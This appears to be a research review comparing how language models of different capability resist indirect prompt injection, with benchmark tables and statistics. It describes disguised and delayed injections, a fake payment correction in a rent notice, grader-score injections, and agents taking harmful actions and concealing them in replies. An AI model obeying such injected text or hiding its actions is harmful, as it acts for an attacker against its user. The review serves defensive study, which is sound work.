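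When an injected instruction seems to serve the user, the model may follow it without noticing that it is choosing a stranger over the user. Nguyen and colleagues saw this in GPT-5, which often carried out injected instructions as though the task required them. A more helpful model may be more exposed to this kind of attack than one that gives up easily, even if it would never knowingly put a stranger's wishes first.

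WASP includes a small test of this idea. Each attack had one version that named the user's task and claimed that the extra step was necessary for it, and another that referred only to "your task". With a system prompt that warned against instructions in web pages, GPT-4o started to follow 22.6% of the injections that named the task and 7.1% of those that didn't. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 50.0% and 32.1%. Both agents were more likely to start following an injection that seemed relevant to their work. However, few of the attacks got further than that, and an attacker can only name the task if they know what the user requested.

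In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) disguised the attacks more thoroughly. They rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks by hand, keeping the attacker's goal, the injection's location and the tool it was meant to trigger. Instead of demanding the harmful action at once, as the original texts did, the new ones placed it after several reasonable steps in a plausible procedure. In a similar case from their later test set, an agent reads a genuine rent increase notice to which the attacker has added a correction. The correction leaves the landlord's real instruction intact but makes a small extra payment appear to be due.

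| Defence | ASR, original attacks | ASR, rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign, which trains the model to resist | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| TSGuard, which checks the agent's proposed actions | 8.3% | 54.2% |
| PIGuard, which scans incoming text | 14.6% | 33.3% |

The rewriting made the attacks both more plausible and slower to take effect. The delay probably matters on its own. When Yang and colleagues sorted a later set of attacks by how long the agent behaved normally before it went wrong, PIGuard's ASR rose from 26.3% to 42.1% as the delay grew.

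These experiments varied the attack, not the model's capability, so they aren't direct evidence that stronger models are more at risk. They do show that disguised attacks get past defences that stop blunt ones. Disguised attacks require more ability from the agent, which has to understand a longer explanation, remember a commitment over several steps and still act on it at the end. In WASP, GPT-4o often lost track of what it was doing soon after the first click. That would have made it a poor target for an attack that takes effect on the fifth click, but an agent that can follow a plan for hours doesn't have that protection.

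It is unclear whether more reasoning helps. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice that a payment isn't part of its task, but also more chances to find a reason why it is. CAVEAT's shopping agents did better with more reasoning, whereas Anthropic measured a higher attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking than without.

### How the risk could rise and then fall

Given the three factors in p, the early findings could be correct for the models of their time but not for later ones. The figures in this example are invented.

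| Model | Understands | Obeys | Carries out | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Stronger, with no training against injection | 90% | 50% | 90% | 41% |
| Strongest, trained against injection | 100% | 2% | 100% | 2% |

The first two models follow the same share of the injections they understand, 50%. The stronger of the two is four times as easy to hijack because it understands more injections and completes more of the attacker's tasks. The strongest model understands every injection and can complete every task, and its p is the lowest of the three only because training has cut the share it follows to 2%. If it followed 50% like the others, its p would be 50%.

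The strongest model's only remaining protection is its refusal to obey injections, so its robustness can disappear quickly. Suppose an attacker discovers a style of injection that the training did not cover, and both the weak and the strongest model obey it 30% of the time. The weak model's p is then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, while the strongest model's p is 30%. GPT-Red's imitation reasoning nearly always worked on GPT-5.1, which shows how effective an unfamiliar style can be against a capable model.

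Training alone can produce the fall in the last row, without greater capability, as in IH-Challenge. Yang and colleagues showed this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it in rounds against an attacker that kept searching for injections the model still obeyed, and rewarded it both for refusing the injection and for continuing the user's task. Its ASR on AgentDojo fell from 36.4% to 4.2%, while the share of tasks it completed when not under attack rose from 63.2% to 77.9%. Its ASR was higher, at 8.1% and 12.4%, against two sets of attacks designed to adapt to the defence. A weak model can therefore have low obedience too, and a strong model whose developer skipped the training would belong in the middle row.

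Later measurements don't show the simple rise that BIPIA found. In a plot of 16 of the models in *INFUSE*, higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, went with slightly lower ASRs. The correlation was −0.28, so differences in the scores would account for only about 8% of the variation in ASR. The plot leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the most capable models in the study. The weak correlation doesn't show that capability has no effect, because we would also expect one if capability raised understanding and execution while training, which differs between developers, lowered obedience.

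Yang and colleagues conjecture that a larger model could be either less or more vulnerable to disguised, delayed attacks. It should be better at reasoning over a long history and checking whether its actions still fit the original task, so it might notice earlier that something has gone wrong. But it should also be better at following instructions, so a plausible request to follow some procedure might persuade it more easily. They tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and leave open which effect is larger.

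## Do the most capable models resist injection best when many are tested together?

Studies that attack a dozen or more models in the same way cover a much wider range of capability than Yang and colleagues did with small models. In these studies, more capable models tend to be slightly harder to hijack, but the trend is too weak to distinguish from chance, and it can reverse when a successful attack is defined differently. A model's developer seems to predict its robustness better than its benchmark scores do.

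### A public competition against 13 models

Dziemian and colleagues organised the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition with 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as a shop's software, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface. The entrants could read the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which action they had to trigger. They didn't know which model they were attacking, because the organisers hid the names and relabelled the models for each entrant.

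The harmful action was always related to the agent's work, so a model couldn't reject an injection just for being off topic. For example, an attack on an agent checking for urgent emails was meant to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that its user would miss the deadline.

Attackers hijacked every model, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini in all 37. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also a capable model, scoring about 85% on GPQA Diamond.

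Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones were more robust. The largest, Opus 4.5, had the lowest attack success rate, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. But part of this gap comes from the scoring, because in most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and then hid it in its reply. Dividing each model's attack success rate by the share of its harmful actions that it also hid gives a rough estimate of how often it took the harmful action at all.

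| Model | ASR | Harmful actions that also passed the second check | Harmful actions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | about 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | about 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | about 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% | about 16% |

The estimates are approximate because nine scenarios used only one of the checks, but they suggest that Haiku took the harmful action about one and a half times as often as Opus, although its ASR was more than two and a half times as high. Much of Opus's lead over Haiku came from hiding the harmful action less successfully after taking it, which helps a user who reads the reply but is different from refusing the injection.

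Across all 13 models, the correlation between GPQA Diamond scores and ASR was −0.31, with a p-value of 0.3. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability. They noted that this agrees with Zou and colleagues' findings from an earlier competition, Agent Red Teaming, published in 2025. That competition covered tool use but not coding or graphical interfaces, and its attackers didn't have to hide the hijack from the user.

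To support their conclusion, Dziemian and colleagues cite Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but Gemini's ASR was 8.5% and Kimi K2's was 4.8%. The comparison is not quite fair because Kimi K2 can't process images, so it wasn't tested on the scenarios with graphical interfaces, where Gemini had its worst ASR, 16.2%. In the tool scenarios, Gemini's ASR was 8.9%. Without the graphical scenarios, Gemini would still have come last of the 13 models, but by a much smaller margin.

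### Running the same attacks on every model

The entrants chose which models to attack and how hard to try, so the models did not all face the same attacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model, testing them on all 13 models and two additional ones. Three of the original models and one of the additions can't read images, so they were tested on only 2,449 of the attacks.

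| Model | Share of the attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (added later) | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with thinking | 30% |
| Kimi K2, without thinking (added later) | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |

The rates are much higher than in the competition because every attack on the list had already worked on some model. The list also favours the two models added later. It includes 344 attacks taken from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than for any other model, and none from Gemini 3 Pro. This can't explain the whole gap between the two Gemini models. Even if all 344 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro again, more than a third of the other attacks must also have worked on it, while only 16% of the full list worked on Gemini 3 Pro. The list is biased against the thinking version of Kimi K2 because it includes attacks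 that had already worked on that version. The thinking version still did better than the version without thinking, so the real benefit of thinking may be somewhat larger than five points.

The attacks that beat the most robust model, Opus 4.5, also worked most widely on other models. Only 44 attacks on the list had originally beaten Opus, and they succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had originally beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Robustness therefore looks partly like a single scale, on which a model that resists hard attacks also resists easy ones. GPQA Diamond scores only weakly predict a model's position on that scale.

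### What a weak correlation can show

A correlation of −0.31 is easy to misread as evidence that capability makes no difference. With so few models, it is compatible with a wide range of true values. The standard way to find that range is to convert the correlation r to a quantity z whose error is easy to calculate:

**z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)**

For r = −0.31 and n = 13 models, Fisher's z is −0.32, with a standard error of 0.32. The 95% interval for z is −0.94 to 0.30, which converts to −0.74 to 0.29 for r. This interval is consistent with more capable models being anywhere from much more robust to slightly less robust.

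So the Arena is poor evidence that capability is irrelevant, because a study would need about 80 models to detect a true correlation of −0.31 four times out of five. But a result of −0.31 would be surprising if stronger models were reliably much easier to hijack, as the early studies seemed to suggest, so the data are evidence against that.

Even this range is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 13 models as independent observations. They came from nine developers. Three were Claude models, two were from OpenAI and two were from Amazon. Models from one developer share much of their data and training, so a third Claude model adds less information than a first model from a new company.

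GPQA Diamond is also an imperfect stand-in for the abilities that matter here. It tests scientific knowledge and reasoning, while an agent under attack has to keep track of who asked for what. A model could get much better at science questions without getting better at that.

### Nineteen models at the command line

*INFUSE* tested a wider range of models, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-5.4. Nguyen and colleagues gave each model up to 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, organising files or configuring software, and planted 56 kinds of attack in the files and program output it would read. Their main harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, lets the model run one terminal command per turn. Across 26,220 runs without defences, the average ASR was 19.6% when measured by the language model judge and 15.4% when measured by the program that looked for concrete traces.

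The correlation between the judge's ASR and MMLU-Pro scores is −0.28, close to the Arena's figure. With 16 models, the same formula gives a range of −0.68 to 0.25. One of the 16, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is a capable model whose ASR was low because of a spending limit, so including it makes capability look more protective than it was.

Comparisons within families don't agree with each other either.

| Family | Model | ASR (judge) | ASR (program) |
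|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama | 3 billion parameters | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama | 8 billion | 22.0% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 18.7% | 11.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 13.8% | 9.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 20.9% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 25.7% | 18.4% |

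The larger model was more robust in the Llama and Gemma families but less robust in Qwen 2.5. GPT-5 was hijacked about three times as often as GPT-5-Nano, the smallest version in its generation. Nano was also a much less useful agent, passing the test scripts on only 21.2% of tasks without an attack, compared with 62.5% for GPT-5. Some of its apparent robustness may therefore be the incompetence that Evtimov and colleagues described in WASP. Incompetence is unlikely to explain all of it, because Nano's attack success rate was also low according to the judge, which could count an attack as successful even if the agent never finished it.

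We can use Nguyen and colleagues' figures to test more directly the difference between being influenced and doing damage. For 18 of the models, they report the share of ordinary tasks that passed the test scripts when there was no attack, which measures how capable the agents were at the work they were doing. This share has a correlation of about 0.03 with the judge's ASR, so the better agents were influenced about as often as the worse ones. However, they left traces of the attack more often, as the correlation with the program's ASR is about 0.53.

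This fits the argument that capability makes a hijacked agent more dangerous without making it more obedient, but it is not conclusive. Without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the highest ASR on both measures, the second correlation falls to about 0.44 and is no longer statistically significant. The program also sometimes counts ordinary work as an attack, such as when an agent has its own reason to write to a file or download something. A more capable agent does more of that work, which could raise its count. The number of attack runs also differed between models, with 1,977 for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and only 94 for Gemini 3 Flash.

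The models that were hijacked most often also tended to take more steps on ordinary tasks, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within each model, though, longer runs on ordinary tasks didn't go with more hijacks. The correlation may therefore come from some other difference between the models, rather than from longer runs exposing an agent to more hostile text.

### The same model in a different harness

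A ranking of models may also depend on the harness. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent and repeated them with the same model and task in two commercial harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) succeeded again.

| Model | Harness | ASR in Mini-SWE-Agent | Successful attacks that worked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 9.5% | 28.0% |
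| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Code | 46.5% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Code | 53.0% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Codex CLI | 46.5% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | Codex CLI | 11.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 15.0% | 16.0% |

Haiku 4.5 was far more robust than GPT-4o-mini in the original harness, but the few attacks that beat it carried over to Claude Code more often than those that beat GPT-4o-mini. The rate for Haiku 4.5 was 28.0%, based on only 25 attacks, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 14% to 48%.

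The experiment shows that an ASR depends on the harness as well as the model, so two models tested in different harnesses are hard to rank. It doesn't show that the commercial harnesses are 78% safer, because it leaves out every attack that had failed in Mini-SWE-Agent, and some of those might have worked in Claude Code or Codex CLI. Some of the attacks that stopped working might also have failed on a second try in the original harness, since many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them against the same models. A full comparison would run every attack in every harness several times.

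### Why the developer confuses the comparison

Developers differ in how much they train their models against injection, and this can distort a correlation between capability and ASR in either direction. A rich company can afford both a stronger model and more of this training, so its models would combine high benchmark scores with low ASRs even if capability itself gave no protection. A company that spends only on capability would produce models with high scores and high ASRs.

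Suppose company A has two models that score 70% and 80% on a science test and have ASRs of 2% and 1%. Company B's models score 80% and 90% and have ASRs of 8% and 6%. In both companies, the stronger model is harder to hijack. But across all four models, the correlation between score and ASR is about +0.49, because company B's models have higher scores on average and also higher ASRs. That correlation could be misread as evidence that capability increases the risk.

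An experiment in INFUSE separates the effects of training and size better than the rankings do. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each with and without Meta's SecAlign training against injection. Every model faced the same 400 combinations of attack and task.

| Version | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 25.8% | 29.6% |
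| With SecAlign training | 11.5% | 7.8% |

SecAlign training reduced the ASR by more than half in the smaller model and by about three quarters in the larger one. Model size made much less difference. The larger model, almost nine times the size, was slightly easier to hijack without the training and slightly harder with it, and the margins of error overlap. Greater capability may help a model learn to resist injection while doing little to protect it otherwise, but the differences are too small to establish this, and the two Llama models come from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3.

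SecAlign's gains were measured against a fixed list of attacks. The 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model was also tested in the Arena, where people could adapt their attacks, and it was among the more vulnerable models there.

Results also differ by developer on a newer benchmark that Anthropic built with Gray Swan, the company that ran the Arena, and with the British and American governments' AI institutes. According to TechFeed, it contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. It replaced a benchmark based on Agent Red Teaming, which had become too easy for Claude models to be informative. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results for nine models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded between 2.0% and 5.9% of the time against the four Claude models, and between 16.5% and 43.9% against the other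 five, Meta's Muse Spark and four OpenAI models.

Every Claude model was more robust than every model from the other companies. Sonnet 5, which sits below the Opus models in Anthropic's range, was the least robust Claude model, yet attackers beat it less than a third as often as they beat GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. Opus 5 was the most robust, though it is not clearly Anthropic's most capable model, since Anthropic describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. These results call for some caution because Anthropic helped build the benchmark and published them. But Claude models also led the Arena, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Claude lead over Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on an older Gray Swan benchmark.

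### Larger and smaller models from one developer

Comparing models that one company released together removes much of this confusion. Sol is the largest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models and generally the most capable. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, Sol scored 60.5 on a test of medical questions for clinicians, while Terra scored 57.7 and Luna 55.7. But the three models ranked in a different order on each of three injection tests.

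| Test and measure | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, average success per attempt | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| OpenAI's known attacks on search and function calling, failure rate | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |

Sol is the most robust on the Gray Swan benchmark, with an attack success rate less than half of Luna's. Against GPT-Red, the order reverses, according to figures in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Terra does best on a third test, which OpenAI runs with known attacks. All three models resisted at least 99.9% of the attacks in a fourth test, on connectors to outside services, so that test can't be used to rank them.

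The Gray Swan result is stronger evidence about size than the GPT-Red result. Its differences between models are much larger, while GPT-Red's success rates against Sol and Luna are less than one percentage point apart. OpenAI had also trained all three models on GPT-Red's injections, so the Gray Swan attacks better indicate how the models handle attacks from other sources.

Training against GPT-Red could explain the reversal. If it taught all three models to refuse nearly all of GPT-Red's injections, the small remaining differences might come from the other steps in p. Sol would understand more of the injections that got past its training and complete more of the attacker's tasks. Sol's better judgment about what its user wants could matter more on attacks that the training covered less well. OpenAI hasn't published the breakdown needed to test this explanation.

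The two measures could also rank models differently, because a success rate within 15 attempts depends on how the successes are spread across scenarios. Suppose attacks on one model always succeed in 3% of scenarios and never in the rest. Its attack success rate is 3% whether the attacker tries once or 15 times. If attacks on another model succeed 2% of the time in every scenario, its rate is lower on one attempt but rises to about 26% over 15 independent attempts. Schneier's quotation gives a single-attempt figure for Sol, 3.1%, but none for Terra or Luna, so the three models could rank differently on one attempt.

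### A simple attack on AI graders

In agent tests, a weak model may obey an injected instruction but fail to complete the attacker's task. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) gave models an injected task that almost any of them could complete. The models graded papers out of ten, and some papers contained an instruction to award full marks, so obeying only required writing a higher number.

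Wanjura and colleagues had each model grade 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers, ten times per paper under each condition, for a total of roughly 40,000 gradings. The injection was either one sentence or a long paragraph claiming authority over all earlier instructions, and it appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the paper.

GPT-4o mini, the weakest model tested, raised its scores by an average of nearly 20 percentage points when a paper contained an injection. The three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, raised theirs by an average of 2.6 points. Claude's scores barely changed. GPT-5.2's changed only slightly, whether it graded with no reasoning or a little, so reasoning doesn't account for its resistance.

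At this low end, greater capability seems to go with better protection, and differences in execution can't explain the result. But the test included only one weak model, which was also older than the others and had older training. INFUSE suggests that GPT-4o-mini may be unusually easy to inject for its ability. Its ASR there was the second highest of the 19 models and twice that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model from the same company.

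Gemini 3 Pro was the exception among the strong models. Its scores rose by more than 10 percentage points when the long injection appeared at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper, but the same text had no effect at the end. GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable to the long injection at the end. Gemini 3 Pro would have looked as robust as Claude in a test that always put the injection at the end, despite the clear difference between them when it was at the beginning of a long paper.

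## Have newer model generations become harder to inject?

The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI are much harder to inject than the ones they replaced. On some tests, the attack success rate fell by about 90% from one release to the next. But one new OpenAI model did no better than its predecessor on an outside test, and one Claude model was far more robust than an earlier one when writing code but only slightly more robust when using a web browser.

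A fair comparison between generations requires the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards for both models. The table therefore compares each company's models on one test at a time. "Within 15" means the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, while "per attempt" means the average success rate over all attempts.

| Model | Date | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
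| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Within 15 | Off | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Within 15 | Off | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mid-2026 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Within 15 | Off | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Within 15 | Off | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Anthropic's browser test | Per attempt | Off | 31.5% with thinking, 17.8% without |
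| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic's browser test | Per attempt | Off | 29.7% with thinking |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mid-2026 | Anthropic's browser test | Per attempt | Off | 0.93% with thinking, 1.01% without |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Anthropic's browser test | Per attempt | Off | 3.70% with thinking, 4.30% without |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Within 15 | Unknown | 20.8% |
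| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Within 15 | Unknown | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | Within 15 | Not stated | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | Within 15 | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | GPT-Red's indirect injections | Per attempt | Not stated | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | GPT-Red's indirect injections | Per attempt | Not stated | 2.87% |
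| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | GPT-Red's indirect injections | Per attempt | Not stated | 0.21% |

The Claude results, and the GPT results on 1,130 attacks, come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. The other GPT results come from OpenAI's card for Astra, except the figure of 97.13% of attacks resisted for GPT-6 Sol, which comes from a news report, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI plots that result in an appendix, but its text describes only a substantial improvement.

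### Claude from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

Anthropic released Opus 5 about two months after Opus 4.8. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the ASR fell from 5.5% to 2.0% within 15 attempts and from 0.5% to 0.2% for a single attempt. If Anthropic ran each of the 1,130 attacks once, only about six worked on Opus 4.8 and about two on Opus 5.

So few attacks succeed that a single one can change the ranking of the best models. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, so there are about 40 attacks for each. If only one of the 40 works on a model, a random choice of 15 will include it 37.5% of the time. Averaged over the 28 scenarios, that one attack adds about 1.3 percentage points to the model's score, which is more than Opus 5's 0.6-point lead over Mythos 5.

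Anthropic's own tests give stronger evidence that Opus 5 improved, because they involve thousands of attempts and many more successes. For coding, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its injections through search and reinforcement learning and uses some ideas from human attackers. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With thinking on, the attack success rate fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. With thinking off, it fell from 17.44% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt fell from 38 to 8.

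Part of that drop may come from how Anthropic prepared the attacker. Shade practised on an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then used it against the latest ones in the same scenarios. If the earlier set included Opus 4.8, Shade had already learned that model's weaknesses but not those of Opus 5, which could make Opus 5 look more resistant by comparison.

In a test of computer use, where the model operates a desktop through its graphical interface, the ASR with thinking fell from 7.14% for Opus 4.8 to 0.54% for Opus 5. Attacks succeeded at least once in 7 of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 1 of 14 against Opus 5. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a breach rate of 78.6% within 200 attempts in a graphical interface, which matches 11 of 14 scenarios. If the test was the same, the number of scenarios with a successful attack fell from 11 to 7 to 1 in under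 six months, although Anthropic may have changed the attacker in between.

Comparing results from different system cards can also be misleading. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment. Three months later, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios, even with thinking on. A harder test is at least as likely an explanation as a weaker model, since Anthropic keeps developing its adaptive tests as the old ones become too easy for Claude models.

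### A smaller model does best in the browser

Anthropic's browser test has 129 environments, which the company keeps out of its training data. Each contains injections by professional attackers, placed where the model is certain to see them. A program checks whether the attack succeeded. The models run in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product in which the agent can use a browser, and face ten attempts in each environment.

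Without safeguards, attacks succeeded about four times as often on Opus 5 and about 32 times as often on Mythos 5 as on Sonnet 5, the least capable of the three. The order reverses on the Gray Swan benchmark, where Sonnet 5 has the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the four Claude models. Sonnet 5 had the lowest ASR in the coding test, at about 0.3%, but it resisted attacks poorly in computer use with thinking off, where its ASR was 6.04%, almost the same as Opus 4.8's 6.21%.

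Mythos 5 is just as inconsistent. Shade succeeded against it in 0.45% of coding attempts, compared with 7.03% for Opus 4.8, yet in the browser the two models were almost equally easy to hijack. Training that concentrated on particular settings would explain these results better than general ability, because a model that could recognise an injection in a code file through general ability should usually recognise one on a web page too. This is a guess, but it fits IH-Challenge's evidence that developers can raise robustness without raising capability.

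Thinking more than halved the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in coding, from 17.44% to 7.03%, but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. It made little difference for Opus 5 in either setting. So an experiment that varies only reasoning effort can support either side of the capability argument, depending on whether it tests coding or browser use.

A better-known result comes from the browser test with safeguards, in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest protection, combines probes that scan incoming text for injections with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but also noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that injection may never be fully solved.

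That zero is due mostly to auto mode rather than the new model. Auto mode also reduced Mythos 5's ASR from 29.7% to zero, and only one of about 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with auto mode on. A zero in 129 environments also doesn't rule out failures elsewhere. If the environments were a random sample, up to about 2.3% of similar ones could be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level.

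An earlier browser test shows the same contrast between safeguards and model generations. Anthropic tested four models from 2025, giving an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment.

| Model | Model alone | With older safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
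| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Sonnet 4.5 was no harder to hijack than Sonnet 4. The improved safeguards cut every model's attack success rate by at least four-fifths. Opus 4.5's rate was 8.0% and the later Opus 4.8's was 31.5%, but they were tested with different attackers, environments and numbers of attempts, so the difference doesn't show that Claude models got worse.

### No gain, then a large one, at OpenAI

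GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly more capable than GPT-5.5. For example, it scored 60.5 on OpenAI's test of medical questions for clinicians, compared with 51.8 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had also trained it on injections written by GPT-Red. Yet its ASR within 15 attempts on the 1,130 Gray Swan attacks was 20.0%, barely below GPT-5.5's 20.8%. Neither the extra capability nor the new training seems to have helped much against attacks from outside OpenAI.

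Anthropic's findings are a reason for caution about OpenAI's internal results. OpenAI reported large gains for GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red's attacks, but Anthropic found a smaller improvement on the Gray Swan benchmark than a company relying on that kind of test would have expected.

GPT-6 Astra improved on both kinds of test, but by different amounts. It resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the ASR fell by a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks, the ASR within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three.

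The difference in the number of attempts doesn't explain this gap. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, rates of 27.0% and 8.5% within 15 attempts would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, which is still only a 3.5-fold difference. A likelier reason is that OpenAI had again used GPT-Red's method to train Astra. Even the smaller gain may not be entirely due to the model, because OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on.

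GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, was somewhat more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol despite being about as capable, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of a new generation from that of greater capability. GPT-6 Sol scored 60.8 on the medical test. It performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol overall on OpenAI's tests of hacking ability and slightly worse at debugging research code. GPT-Red's attack success rate was 2.87% against GPT-6 Sol, about a quarter lower than the 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

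Astra's ASR on the same test was about one-fourteenth of GPT-6 Sol's. OpenAI used the same types of data and training for both, so this is some of the better evidence that greater capability protects a model. But OpenAI may have trained Astra, its flagship, longer against injection. The GPT-5.6 results also point the other way, since the largest model was slightly easier to hijack on this test than the two smaller ones.

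OpenAI also ran a test that it doesn't classify as prompt injection, although it fits the definition used here. An agent with a browsing task can't reach the internet but can find a message board with posts that appear to be from other agents. The posts encourage it to do things such as disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. GPT-6 Sol complied in 11% of the runs in which it found the board.

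The Astra result is encouraging because the setting is unlike an ordinary poisoned email. But OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour. If it made those revisions while observing GPT-5.6 Sol, they would have targeted that model's weaknesses more than Astra's. The results within the GPT-6 family also don't follow capability. Luna, the cheapest of the three models, never followed the instructions and, unlike Astra, never tried to communicate on the board.

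### Why two companies report different scores for one model

Anthropic's card reports an attack success rate of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark, while OpenAI's reports 27.0%. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports 2.0%, while the chart in OpenAI's card reportedly shows 4.8%. All four figures are for success within 15 attempts.

Both companies can be right, because they used different sets of attacks. Anthropic's 1,130 attacks came from a competition in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's 1,810 came from that quarter and from another competition in April. The later attackers may have found better techniques or been given scenarios that were harder to defend.

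A rough calculation suggests that the new attacks in the April set succeeded nearly twice as often as the old ones. Suppose OpenAI's set contains all of Anthropic's attacks plus 680 new ones, and each group counts towards the score in proportion to its size. For the total to be 27.0%, the ASR on the new attacks would have to be about 39%, compared with 20.0% on the old ones. The companies may also have run the models differently. Anthropic tested its competitors' models through their public services, with whatever safeguards those had, while OpenAI had direct access to its own.

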